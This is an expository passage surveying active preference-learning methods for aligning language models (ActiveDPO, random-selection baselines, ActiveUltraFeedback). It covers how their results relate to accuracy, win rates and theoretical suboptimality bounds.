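APO measures uncertainty with fixed features, although developers usually train a language model's features along with everything else. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, replaced the features with gradients. The gradient of a response's reward records how the reward would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. If g(x,a) is this gradient under the reward that the current language model implies, the difference vector becomes

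z = g(x,a) − g(x,a'),

and the algorithm labels the pair with the largest √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V is the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs it has already selected. Unlike the practical version of APO, it updates V after each selection within a batch, so it avoids filling a batch with near-duplicates.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also rescale every gradient to length 1, because its size depends on the length of the response. In the theory behind the rule, they prove that the error in a reward difference is at most a multiple of this uncertainty plus a small constant for very wide, fully connected neural networks. They argue that this bound extends to language models.

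*ActiveDPO* (ICLR 2026) tested its selection rule on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B in two separate tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the algorithm selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. A reward model trained on human judgements supplied the labels and also scored the final responses. The paper reports consistently higher average rewards than random selection, APO and APL.

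APO performed inconsistently in these tests, and APL did worse than random selection on Llama-2. The comparison with APO was not entirely equal, because Lin and colleagues ran APO in its original form, which keeps the starting model's responses, while their own method collected new responses as the model improved. They also note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models and on very noisy data. In one of their tests, the methods performed nearly equally by the last round.

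One list of comparisons may not suit every model. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The same dataset produced the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. A design computed from one model's features may therefore be a poor choice for another model.

### Where random selection did as well

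*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with a rule based on APL. The rule first selects the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable. From the responses to those prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. The model being trained generated all candidate responses. Both methods had the same labelling budget, and Oh and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds.

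The table shows their results with models from the GPT-5 family, which supplied the labels and judged the trained model against its starting version.

| Task | Trained model | Labeller and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
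| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random selection did better in all six. The experiments also used three open reward models as judges. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of all 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and the active rule in the other 10. Each cycle of selection and training took about 181 seconds with the active rule, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time could be worthwhile if it reduced the number of expensive human labels needed, but here the active rule brought no consistent gain.

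Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still help by preventing collapse, in which a model loses its general abilities during training. On harmlessness prompts with Gemma-2B, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 and 12.4 points with two of the reward models under random selection, but barely changed under the active rule. Their results on instructions do not show the same benefit. With Llama-3.2-3B and the weakest reward model, accuracy fell by 9.4 points under the active rule and rose by 1.1 under random selection.

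The rule that Oh and colleagues tested ignores the design matrix and even favours pairs with large predicted differences, which are the least informative under the Bradley-Terry model. Their results therefore do not refute APO. Oh and colleagues also point out that none of their models has more than 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

### Near-ties or clear differences

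Researchers disagree about whether to label pairs that are close in quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends labeling them because their outcomes are the most ambiguous. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had more success labeling pairs that are far apart in quality.

In one experiment, 30 open models from 12 families each responded to every prompt. An ensemble of small neural networks estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. The learner then selected two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judged which was better. The experiment included two new selection rules. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest plausible difference in reward. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two random sets of rewards that fit the data, then selects the best response according to one set and the worst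 according to the other.

Melikidze and colleagues report that these rules matched or exceeded methods without active selection with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. The new rules also outperformed a rule that picks the most uncertain pair for each prompt, which is close to what APO does within a prompt. The experiment required the learner to label one pair for every prompt, so it did not test the choice of prompts, which is the reason random sampling fails in Das and colleagues' theoretical example.

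Comparisons with a clear difference in quality may work better because of how DPO uses labels. In the theory, a label only measures a reward difference, but DPO also uses it to make the model more likely to produce the winner and less likely to produce the loser, which helps little if the two are almost equally good. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the new rules also produced better separate reward models. A language model's judgements may be less reliable on near-ties, which would make those labels less useful for both DPO and training reward models.

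The source of the responses may explain why selection helped in this study but not in the one by Oh and colleagues. Responses from a single model are often similar in quality, so it may matter little which two the learner compares. Responses from 30 models vary much more. Neither study changed only the pool of responses while keeping the selection rule fixed, so this explanation remains untested.

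### Accuracy, win rate and the suboptimality gap

The theorems bound lost reward, but the experiments measure accuracy on held-out pairs, average reward, win rates and benchmark scores. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however much reward it loses. Suppose a reward model orders responses at random in half of all pairs, where their rewards differ by only 0.02, and orders the rest correctly. It is 75% accurate, and choosing the response it scores higher in each pair loses 0.005 in reward on average. A second model that is wrong on only 1% of pairs, where the rewards differ by 10, is 99% accurate but loses 0.1 on average.

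Win rates can mislead too, especially if the same reward model supplies the labels and scores the result. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma-2B's responses got shorter until all 16 sampled were empty, but its win rate against the starting model rose above 70%.

Most of these measures are also averages, whereas APO's guarantee concerns the worst context. In the pool with one odd prompt in 10,000, an optimal design greatly reduces the largest squared uncertainty, but the average over the pool is 2/T with either method, provided T is large enough for random sampling to have reached the odd prompt. An average score could therefore miss the whole advantage that the theory predicts. (The calculations under this heading are not in the papers.)

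Selection can also improve an average score by avoiding pairs whose labels give little information. Suppose there is one feature, and 90% of pairs have a difference vector a tenth as long as the others. Labelling only the other 10% reduces the average squared uncertainty by a factor of about nine. This could explain APO's large saving on film reviews, if many of the pairs had nearly identical features. Das and colleagues do not report how the difference vectors were distributed, or how well random pairs measured the worst-covered direction.

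The budgets are also too small for the bounds to be informative. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 features, so with 400 labels d/√T is about 38, even without the factor √κ. If S = 5, no policy can fall short of the best by more than 10. APO's success at this budget shows that the film review task is much easier than the worst problem the theorem covers.

None of these papers fits a curve to the gap as T grows or reports an exponent, so the experiments do not test the 1/√T rate. The test by Aouad and colleagues comes closest, but they measured the improvement over a policy that ignores rewards, not the shortfall from the best policy.

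An experiment with simulated labels could measure the exponent. In the film review task, the classifier's score could serve as the true reward. Researchers could then find the best response to each prompt in a fixed pool and draw noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model. They would have to use a greedy policy or weaken the KL penalty as T grows. Increasing the budget from 400 to 3,200 labels would then divide the gap by about 2.8 if it shrinks as 1/√T, and by 8 if it shrinks as 1/T.
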